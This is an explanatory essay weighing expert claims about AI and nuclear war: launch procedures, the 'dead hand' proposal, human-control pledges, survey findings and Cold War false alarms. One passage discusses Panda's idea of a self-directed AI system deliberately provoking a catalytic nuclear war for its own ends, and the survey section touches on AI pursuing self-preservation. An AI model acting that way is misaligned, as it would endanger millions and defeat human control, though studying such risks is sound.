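# Should expert opinion on AI and nuclear war be trusted?

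## Who counts as an expert on AI and nuclear war, and what do they make claims about?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) at different speeds. Specialists disagree about whether this makes nuclear war more likely. Many of them advise governments, and almost nobody outside their circle can check what they tell the public.

In June 2026, P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, announced in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* the "good news" that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. That October, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could trigger one by amplifying leaders' mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist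 who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security policy. Readers have no obvious way to test either claim, because much about the systems involved is secret, AI models change every few months, and the only nuclear attacks took place in 1945.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson has to decide which of two disagreeing experts is more credible. He listed five kinds of evidence that can help, including the experts' track records. In practice, most people defer, which means they believe something because an expert says it, without judging the reasons themselves. Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives a stricter account, in which treating someone as an authority on a subject means accepting any of that person's judgments about it, whatever other reasons one has. Some philosophers think this goes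 too far and would treat experts as advisers, whose judgments are strong evidence but no more than that. On either view, the layperson needs to know what subject the expert is an expert in.

### How a launch decision works, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that a state uses to detect attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American version is the best documented. It is made up of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

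The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), which draws partly on interviews with former officials, describes how the military would alert the president to a missile attack. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it leaves its silo. Ground stations pass the data to three command centers, where warning crews judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they are confident enough, they alert increasingly senior people, and the president may hear of the missile within minutes of its launch. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect it in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch. The military wants this second source because of a principle it calls "dual phenomenology", which says that the assessment should draw on two independent sources that work by different physics,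 such as infrared and radar. A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will probably not cause one in the other.

Meanwhile, advisers join an emergency conference by secure line. If the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, this becomes a formal decision conference. The president can pick an option from the "Black Book" of prepared plans, ask for a new plan, or wait. If the president orders a strike, which requires nobody else's agreement, the Pentagon's command center sends the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

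Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a missile from Russia takes roughly thirty minutes to arrive, which leaves the president a few moments to decide. The president could order a launch before radar has confirmed an attack, but does not have to, because enough American weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate later.

In an article quoted by PC Gamer, a WIRED journalist described a nuclear launch as "a hundred little decisions, all of them made by humans". AI could play a part in many of those decisions.

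Early warning is the obvious place to use AI because it is already semi-automated, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the Joint Staff, considers this use in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Software could combine live sensor data with records of earlier missile launches and intelligence on an enemy's readiness. Long thinks the danger of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of one from the existing system. Dumbacher is warier and calls getting good training data for such a model a notable challenge. Satellites have recorded many test launches, but no recording of a nuclear missile attack exists.

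In intelligence analysis, Long writes, machine learning already does much of the first sorting of American satellite images, which are the basis for much military targeting. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that if AI lets one state track another's nuclear forces continuously, the second state may doubt that its weapons would survive an attack and may be tempted to fire first in a crisis. That danger would exist even if neither state used AI in its launch system.

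Decision support is software that gathers, sorts or recommends for a human who still makes the decision. Long describes it as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the president reads the Black Book on a tablet. Higher up, the tablet links to databases, then offers information that the president seems to want but has not asked for. At the top, it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Each rung looks like a small step from the last but is probably riskier. The usual fear is automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment. Al-Sibai reports an extreme version of this fear in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*, in which leaders rely so heavily on AI guidance that they launch whenever it recommends it.

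The last topic is the launch itself. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once switched on, could enable a launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions held. The United States and China both stated in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to launch. It is unclear whether either country has acted on that statement since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

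Experts also make claims about how far AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that such work is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes integration as already "underway". Both descriptions can be true, since Scharre and Depp also mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of command systems.

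### The people called experts

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes a July 2026 session on AI in nuclear weapon systems that brought together an analyst from the Carnegie Endowment, an OpenAI staff member, a scholar from Nagasaki University, a Nobel laureate in physics and a Nobel Peace laureate. This mix is typical of the debate, in which "expert" covers at least six kinds of people who know very different things.

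Nuclear strategists study deterrence, arms races and past crises, and they know what states have planned and feared. But few of them have worked on AI models, and their own field has few settled results. Ankit Panda, a strategist at the Carnegie Endowment, concedes in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that people still argue strongly over the lessons of the nuclear age.

Serving and retired officers know the procedures from inside and have rehearsed them. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded American nuclear forces, told the Federation of American Scientists about exercises in which the staff had to plan for scenarios that no existing guidance covered. Insiders disagree even on simple matters, such as how the president would learn of an attack. Some say it might be through a direct call to a cell phone, while Kehler describes a formal procedure. Officers also often make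 broader judgments that don't follow from knowing the procedures. Bob Latiff, a retired Air Force major general, said that AI is "like electricity" and will find its way into everything. John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, judges that the risks of much faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, according to the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

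AI researchers know how people build and train models, and how the models fail. They can say that a model is "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. But they tend not to understand nuclear operations or how leaders behave in a crisis.

Analysts at think tanks read across all these fields and know the documents, the arguments and the people. Some have served in government, including Dumbacher, who worked on the American side of the 2024 statement with China. Analysts usually rely on others for the engineering, and the president's guidance on nuclear use is classified.

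Psychologists such as Slovic know how people weigh evidence under pressure and respond to very large numbers of deaths, but their experiments can't include a president who believes missiles are on the way. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events on any subject and later check how accurate they were. The best of them, called superforecasters, are mostly generalists with a measured record of unusual accuracy. Forecasters have almost no past cases of nuclear war to practice on.

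Nobody seems to be expert in the whole question. When the Federation of American Scientists brought more than sixty specialists together in February 2026, participants complained of a "translation problem". Policymakers often do not know the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers often do not know nuclear operations well enough to foresee what their systems would do there. The meeting ended without a common view on whether AI makes the nuclear world safer. In 2025, Jon Wolfsthal, then the Federation's director of global risk, said that "nobody really knows what AI is." Even so, when the reporter behind Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* asked about a dozen nuclear experts about AI, they said that a merger of the two technologies was inevitable and had probably begun.

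Bringing the groups together helps less than one might hope, because each expert is still a layperson on most of the question and defers to the others. Grundmann imagines a man named Max who knows no advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is nearly always right, but he is not a mathematician. An AI researcher who has learned about launch procedures from a general is in the same position, as is a general who has learned about language models from the researcher.

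### Four kinds of claim

The specialists also make different kinds of claims, often in the same paragraph. In a hypothetical case, the United States is testing a new AI tool that reads satellite and radar data and reports whether an attack looks real.

Some claims are about how a system behaves, for example that a tool raises half as many false alarms as the current software. Engineers and AI researchers can test these claims if they have realistic data.

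*Duty officers will believe the tool's alarms more readily than they believed the old ones.* This claim is about how people use a system in a crisis, so the engineers' tests are not evidence for or against it. If it is true, the danger can grow even if the engineers are right about the software. Suppose the tool halves the number of false alarms, but officers are three times as likely to pass each one up the chain. Senior commanders then receive 1.5 times as many false alarms as before (0.5 × 3).

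Even a psychologist who has measured the officers' trust in the tool exactly can't say whether it makes nuclear war less likely over the next ten years. That depends on how many crises occur in those years, how presidents respond to an alarm, and how Russia and China react once they hear of the tool. Nuclear war can also start without a false alarm. Dumbacher reports that most analysts now see miscalculation or escalation, in a crisis or a conventional war, as the greater risk.

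*The United States should install the tool.* A forecaster with a perfect estimate of the probability of war could not settle this claim either, because someone has to decide how much risk of a false alarm to accept in exchange for a smaller risk of missing a real attack. That decision is partly a value judgment.

In practice, claims shift from one kind to another. Singer's article cites a King's College London study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulations. That figure describes how models play a game. It does not measure whether an officer would take a model's advice, still less the probability of war. Long, a political scientist, also makes a claim about system behavior in his remark about modest false alarms. His knowledge of the present warning system gives the claim some weight, but his comparison is an informed guess, because the specialists at the February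 meeting thought that the science of testing advanced models was still young and that existing tests might not suit military uses.

The distinction also shows that Singer disagrees with Slovic and Lin less than it appears from their headlines. Singer denies that AI will start a war, but adds the "bad news" in AI Frontiers that AI makes humans more likely to start one. Slovic and Lin also worry about humans.

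### Objective and reputational experts

Goldman distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones. An objective expert has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is correct. A person can be one without being the other, and Grundmann mentions as examples the unrecognized genius and the charlatan whom everybody consults.

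Objective expertise is specific to a domain, but a person's reputation can carry over into other domains. Andre Geim, the physicist on the July panel, won the Nobel Prize in 2010. The prize is excellent evidence that he knows physics, but by itself it is no evidence that he knows about early-warning software or how presidents behave. An audience may well treat him as an authority on all three.

Goldman also requires an expert to hold a substantial body of truths, not just to know more than other people. Grundmann's example is Franz Gall, who founded phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull. Gall knew more about phrenology than anyone, but he was never an expert on character, because skulls do not reveal it. The probability of nuclear war could be a similar subject. Even the best-informed person may know too little to give a reliable answer, in which case the subject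 has no objective experts in the full sense.

Goldman also allows a weaker sense of expertise, in which someone can be an expert by thoroughly knowing the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it, even without having the right answer to the main question. Many specialists on AI and nuclear war are experts in at least this sense. A layperson can learn from them what people have tested, what remains secret and which arguments have received a good reply. But this kind of expertise is not enough to justify deferring to their estimate of the danger.

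In these terms, a "so-called expert" is someone who is a reputational expert on a subject but not an objective one. Calling someone this is a factual claim, so whoever makes it has to show that the person lacks the knowledge. An unwelcome conclusion isn't enough evidence, and neither is a single mistake, because an objective expert has more true beliefs than other people but can still have false ones. The label can also fit a person on one subject and not another. In the same interview, a retired general may be an objective expert on how an order reaches a submarine and a so-called expert on what a language model will do in a crisis.

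## Where do the experts agree and disagree?

Almost every specialist in this debate thinks that a human should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026) calls this the "one thing nearly everyone can agree on" in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Presidents Biden and Xi both endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Judging from PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*, the specialists whom WIRED consulted in 2025 also seem to have thought that a human should make the launch decision.

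Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the pledge to every nuclear-armed state or, if a joint statement isn't feasible, having leaders make it individually. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also includes human control among its principles, but warns that states would find it hard to verify any agreement restricting AI.

Experts agree that a human should make the final decision about using nuclear weapons. Even the two best known for breaking with the consensus say they don't want to give AI that authority. But the agreement doesn't cover the many decisions that lead up to that one, or what counts as human control.

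### The "dead hand" proposal

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an AI system able to order nuclear retaliation. They worried that there would be too little time to respond to an attack. A submarine-launched missile takes about fifteen minutes to arrive, half as long as a land-based one, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes.

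They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, but it would have to absorb the attack before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to attack. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, in the hope that shared fear would lead to arms control. They thought all three had drawbacks. Under their fourth option, the president would choose responses ahead of time, and software would detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it. They admitted that such software could not learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, as a program learns the board game Go.

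The proposal was poorly received. Matt Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, compared it to the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film and reported the objections of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz pointed out that, without data from real attacks, engineers would have to train the system entirely on simulations. He also raised the problem of automation bias. In one study that Field describes, pilots said they would not trust an automated fire warning without corroboration. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards they wrongly told the experimenters that there had been corroboration. Finally, Horowitz argued that the United States doesn't need the system because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike happens only after somebody has already suffered a first one.

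The pair have more than four decades of experience in the Pentagon's nuclear work between them, but O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that they misjudged how the missiles affect warning time. Russia's new hypersonic glider, the Avangard, rides up on a rocket and then glides and maneuvers toward its target. Over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more warning, not less. They might not know where the gliders would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Submarine-launched cruise missiles are harder to detect, but the United States has faced that threat since the Cold War.

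This dispute is unresolved. In AI Frontiers, P. W. Singer writes that gliders cut decision time from 15 to 30 minutes to under 10, because they steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. Singer and O'Brien may be measuring from different moments. Infrared satellites should see the rocket that lifts a glider about as early as they see any other rocket, but radar, the second source of warning, detects a low-flying object later. If so, gliders mostly hurt a president who insists on radar confirmation before retaliating but also wants to launch before the warheads land, while a president prepared to wait out the attack loses much less.

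Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, restated the idea in more detail. In peacetime, a new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the choice that best fits the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a human would be brought in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already decided.

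On that reading, an automatic launch is compatible with the Biden–Xi sentence. O'Brien would surely reject this, because he thinks a computer should never make a strategic decision, whatever the threat. The disagreement is partly about when the human has to decide. A president who authorizes an automatic launch in January can't take into account that an alarm in June looks wrong. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Horowitz told Field the danger is that the future Petrov defers to the machine, "or that there is no Petrov."

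### Would any government hand over the launch?

Singer thinks leaders will not let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, now or later. Such a system would lack training data, an enemy could feed it false inputs, and American law calls for a human in the loop. Singer concedes that technology and laws can change, and relies mainly on the political argument that leaders are confident in their own judgment and will not give away the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed it would also face voters, only 3 percent of whom think that people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

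Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because the requests were published, and a military that wanted an automated launch system would have good reason to keep that secret.

In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, MIT specialist Austin Long starts from the same fact about authoritarian leaders but reaches a different conclusion. The Soviet Union had no clear succession, and its civilian leaders and military did not trust each other. Other governments can prepare for the death of their leaders by naming successors or letting lower commanders launch. The Soviet leadership would do neither, so it built the semi-automated Perimetr. Long can imagine a ruler in that position today being tempted by an AI copy of his own judgment. He calls this the extreme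 end of the risk spectrum and doubts that anyone knows whether such a copy is possible.

Long's argument is stronger, at least for what happens after a leader's death. As Singer says, a ruler who trusts nobody will keep the decision while alive, but the same distrust makes it attractive to leave the decision to a machine afterward, because a machine can't plot to take over early. It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union did what Singer thinks no government will do, because experts describe Perimetr differently. Long mentions no human role once the leadership has switched it on, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official, so a human still decided whether to launch.

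Schwartz and Horowitz also describe a motive for automating nuclear launch that Singer leaves out, which is to make threats more believable. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Ordinarily the threat is hard to believe, because NATO could retaliate and Russia's leaders would be choosing their own destruction. If a computer will carry out the threat automatically, their reluctance no longer matters. Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to members of the British parliament and to the general public. Respondents found the automated threat more credible than the ordinary one and were more willing to back down.

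The experiment shows that an automated threat might work, which gives a reckless government a reason to make one. It does not show that any leader would accept the risk of a software fault destroying their own country. So "never" looks too strong as a claim about all nine nuclear states, though Singer could well be right about the United States.

### Humans who decide badly

Most of the other worries are about cases where a human still makes the decision. Singer thinks that AI raises the risk of war by affecting people, and that the machine speed of new missiles is only one of the ways it does so.

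Another is the arms race. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched about 59 percent as many capital ships as Britain, and it still fought the Royal Navy to a draw in 1916. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. But leaders seem to think of AI as winner-takes-all. None would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI, so every advance by the other side looks to them like a possible catastrophe.

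Singer's remaining mechanism is miscalculation. A government can count an enemy's ships, but it can't easily measure the enemy's AI or even its own. During the Cold War, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, but neither gap existed. Before 1914, leaders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, but they favored the defender. Singer hears people say today that AI favors the attacker. All this is argument from analogy, and it depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

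Slovic and Lin focus more on how a single leader thinks. Their central idea is psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings not to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran. The war was winnable, but a nuclear strike on a city would end it sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among people told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million.

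When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 percent, apparently because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin therefore worry about the Pentagon's current review, which is meant to give presidents more nuclear options.

The participants all had accurate casualty figures. This matters most to the argument because it implies that more accurate AI would not fix the problem. In a hypothetical exercise Slovic and Lin describe, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. Slovic and Lin want institutions that restrain leaders even when AI puts them under pressure to act.

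The experiment is good evidence about numbing, at least among members of the public who answer a survey and bear no responsibility for the result. It did not involve AI, so it did not test the plausible inference that AI makes numbing worse by sending leaders more information than they can absorb.

Jon Wolfsthal and Jacquelyn Schneider have a third worry, that the human role will shrink without anyone choosing to abolish it. Wolfsthal told WIRED that he expected somebody to say that "we need to automate this system and parts of it", which would create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. He also told Politico that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Hirsh adds that specialists find it increasingly hard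 to separate decisions about nuclear targets and escalation from decisions about conventional weapons, where AI is spreading fast.

Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, including some in which language models play the decision-makers. Futurism describes two fears. One is that Russia and China may bring AI into their command structures, and that the American commitment to human control may erode in response. The other is that officials may trust a flawed system's prediction that war is unavoidable.

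An incident that CNN reported in September 2026 makes the second fear easier to take seriously. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. They were relying on an intelligence report that an analyst had written using AI, and it was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the error, and one of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Schneider told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source.

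How the analyst used the software isn't public, and someone did catch the mistake. But the case shows how little the pledge on human control covers, since humans made every decision about the ship and no nuclear system was involved.

### The case that AI lowers the risk

Experts who expect benefits from AI usually start with how much humans miss. O'Brien thinks the dead hand is likely to lead to disaster, but makes a strong case for using AI in intelligence. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, whose defenders could have used nuclear weapons against the troops. Software that connects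 such records in minutes could keep leaders from attacking without knowing what their troops would face.

The volume of data has grown greatly since then. O'Brien cites a 2014 finding that the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors collected. He also notes that warning systems exist as much to assure leaders that nobody is attacking them as to raise the alarm. A leader with good reason to feel safe is less likely to launch in a panic. Of the arguments for AI in this field, this one addresses the fear of miscalculation most directly.

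Long adds more routine benefits. AI that sorts satellite images may prevent targeting errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. AI could also predict when equipment will fail, help prevent mistakes like the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons in 2007, and find new routes for messages after an attack on communications. Long suggests that software able to reassign missiles when one fails might let a country keep fewer weapons, though he ranks a version that redesigns an attack in real time among the riskier uses of AI.

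Human analysts missed the nuclear cargo on the Soviet ship in 1962, while an analyst using AI reported nuclear cargo that wasn't on the Chinese ship in 2026. An optimist can say that better software will reduce both kinds of error. This seems likely in maintenance and logistics, where engineers can check the results every day, but it is less clear in a crisis. Slovic and Lin would add that even a correct report might not have calmed anyone in 1962. News of warheads in Cuba could have persuaded the White House to call off an invasion, or to bomb sooner.

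The two sides also disagree about the effects of faster analysis. It could leave the president more minutes to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster answer. A panelist at the Federation's 2026 roundtable said that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels such as diplomacy give adversaries time to hold back.

### What the 2026 roundtable settled

The Federation held that meeting in Washington on February 10, 2026, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The participants were impatient with talk of being "pro-AI" or "anti-AI". They divided the possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to decision support and the direction of forces. They considered research less risky but thought decision support could carry extreme risks. The Federation's advice was to "specify the function,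 specify the system, specify the human role" before judging the danger.

This is sensible advice, and it resolves some apparent disagreements. Someone who favors AI for maintenance does not disagree with someone who opposes it for launch advice. But other disagreements remain, some of them within the Federation's own document. Long calls the added risk of false alarms from AI in early warning modest, while the summary of the discussion says that using AI to combine warning data may make accidental error more likely. Participants agreed that the risks of AI in surveillance are manageable, yet the same document acknowledges that surveillance good enough to find hidden weapons could tempt their owner to fire first.

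The Federation's policy options include "firebreaks", which would bar agencies from moving a support tool toward decision-making without new tests and new authorization. This would directly address Wolfsthal's worry. But the participants did not endorse the options individually, and most doubted that governments could copy the nuclear nonproliferation system for AI.

### Why AI researchers disagree about catastrophe

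AI researchers disagree about the wider question of whether advanced AI could cause any kind of catastrophe. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten answered. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a dozen were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

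Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, none of them about nuclear weapons, before and after reading a short passage. Finally, they said when they thought anyone should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw it as a potential agent with drives of its own. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements, so the two clusters are less separate than this description suggests.

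Field's best-known finding is that the respondents who knew least about safety research worried least. One of the four safety ideas in the survey was instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

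Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But skepticism could instead be why some people don't know them, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is silly. A few safety researchers, who both know the terms and worry, could also produce much of the pattern. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at -0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the differences in the other.

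The reading passages offer a rough test of Field's explanation. If ignorance were the main cause of calm, reading a good argument should have raised concern, but opinions moved only slightly and Field could not show a significant effect. This is only weak evidence against his explanation, because the passages took just a few minutes to read.

Experts on nuclear war now also disagree about whether AI is a tool or an agent. Lowther and McGiffin treat AI as a set of narrow tools, and the dangers Singer describes all come from humans. Prompted by the AI mishaps of summer 2026, Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, asks whether an AI system acting for itself could cause a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear states against each other for its own benefit. In the literature, the third party is usually a smaller state or a terrorist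 group. Singer's argument about proud leaders does not apply to a war started by such an AI, because no government would need to delegate anything to it. Panda calls the problem plausible in the near term, but he also asks readers to humor him, and he knew of nobody who had written about it before.

### What each dispute turns on

| Dispute | Positions | Turns mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Do new missiles leave leaders too little time? | Lowther and McGiffin and Singer say yes; O'Brien says that gliders give more warning | Technology |
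| Would AI in early warning add many false alarms? | Long expects a modest risk; Horowitz distrusts training on simulated data | Technology |
| Will any government automate a launch? | Singer says no; Long and Schwartz and Horowitz see motives for some states | Human behavior |
| Does better information make leaders safer? | O'Brien and Long expect that it can; Slovic and Lin say that accuracy is not enough | Human behavior |
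| Will support tools take over the decision bit by bit? | Wolfsthal and Schneider fear so; Singer expects leaders to keep hold of it | Human behavior |
| Could an AI system provoke a war for its own ends? | Panda thinks it plausible; Singer looks for the danger in humans | Technology and probability |
| Which danger should governments tackle first? | Singer says arms races and fast missiles; Slovic and Lin say leaders' own impulses | Probability and values |
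| May a president settle the response in advance and leave the rest to a machine? | Lowther and McGiffin say yes, to guarantee retaliation; O'Brien says never | Values |

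## What evidence do the experts have?

A fire commander with twenty years of experience can sometimes sense that a floor is about to collapse and order the crew out before knowing why, while an equally experienced stockbroker may feel just as sure about a share and do no better than chance. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career on errors in human judgment, and Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure, such as firefighters, but they disagreed less than they had expected.

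In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough that signs the expert can see now are a good guide to what will happen next. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback on who was right. Confidence is not evidence that either condition is met, because people often feel confident without meeting them.

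Weather forecasters are in a good position by this standard. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain for Tuesday knows by Tuesday night whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year. The physics of the atmosphere also stays the same from year to year.

Nuclear strategists have never seen two nuclear-armed states attack each other with nuclear weapons. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons of its own. Strategists can study crises, but they can rarely tell from a crisis which of them was right. If Russia doesn't attack Estonia this year, one strategist can say that deterrence worked and another that Russia never meant to attack. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as areas where outcomes are effectively unpredictable.

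They do mention warfare as an environment that, like poker, is uncertain but still has regularities to learn. This seems right for conventional war, since there have been thousands of battles and officers can study what worked. It doesn't obviously carry over to a kind of war that has never happened.

The same person can also have good intuition for one task but not another. Warning crews see many real missile tests and soon find out what each launch was, so a retired warning officer's feeling that a signal looks odd deserves a lot of trust. The officer may feel equally sure about what a president would do after an alarm, but has had no experience to correct that feeling.

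Strategists may still know something about nuclear war. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but experts can also argue from evidence that other people can inspect. There has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states to study, so specialists rely on near misses and simulated crises. Since September 2026, they have also had a reported case of an AI error that nearly led to the use of force.

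### Near misses

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon, and the bomber and missile command in Nebraska showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from an exercise designed to look like a real attack had got into the live warning system.

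On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites set off a false alarm when their sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flare of a missile engine. Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction. He had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and the system showed only five. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the ground radars showed nothing. Decades later, he said he had thought the odds that the alarm was false were about fifty-fifty.

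Petrov's doubts about the equipment came from working with it, which is the kind of experience Kahneman and Klein trust. His belief about how the Americans would attack came from an untested theory, and American planners had been preparing smaller nuclear strikes since the 1970s. He was right about the alarm, but one of his reasons was probably weaker than he thought.

People who fear an accidental war cite these two cases, and so do people who think the safeguards work. Both can cite them because the risk depends on how often serious false alarms happen and how likely each one is to end in war. A false alarm that ends harmlessly is evidence that alarms happen, but also that they can happen without a war. Suppose historians find that there were twenty serious alarms in the Cold War instead of ten. Alarms were then twice as common as people thought, but each was probably less dangerous, since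 all twenty ended in peace. The larger number by itself should hardly change anyone's estimate of the overall danger.

Experts also can't tell from the record how dangerous a typical alarm is. If each of ten alarms had a 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance that all ten would end harmlessly was about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). If each had a 1 percent chance, it was about 90 percent, and if each had a 0.1 percent chance, about 99 percent. Ten harmless alarms are therefore some evidence against the 10 percent figure, but they barely help to settle a disagreement between an expert who believes 1 percent and one who believes 0.1 percent, a tenfold difference in danger.

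During the 1979 alarm, officers compared the screens with independent sensors, as the system was designed to let them do, so the case is fairly good evidence that this safeguard works. The 1983 case is harder to interpret because so much seems to have depended on one man, Petrov. The Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither country could have decided on a nuclear strike from a single source of data without confirmation from radar and other systems. If so, Petrov was one barrier among several. But Russia has an interest in saying this, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done with a report of five incoming missiles when relations with Washington were very bad.

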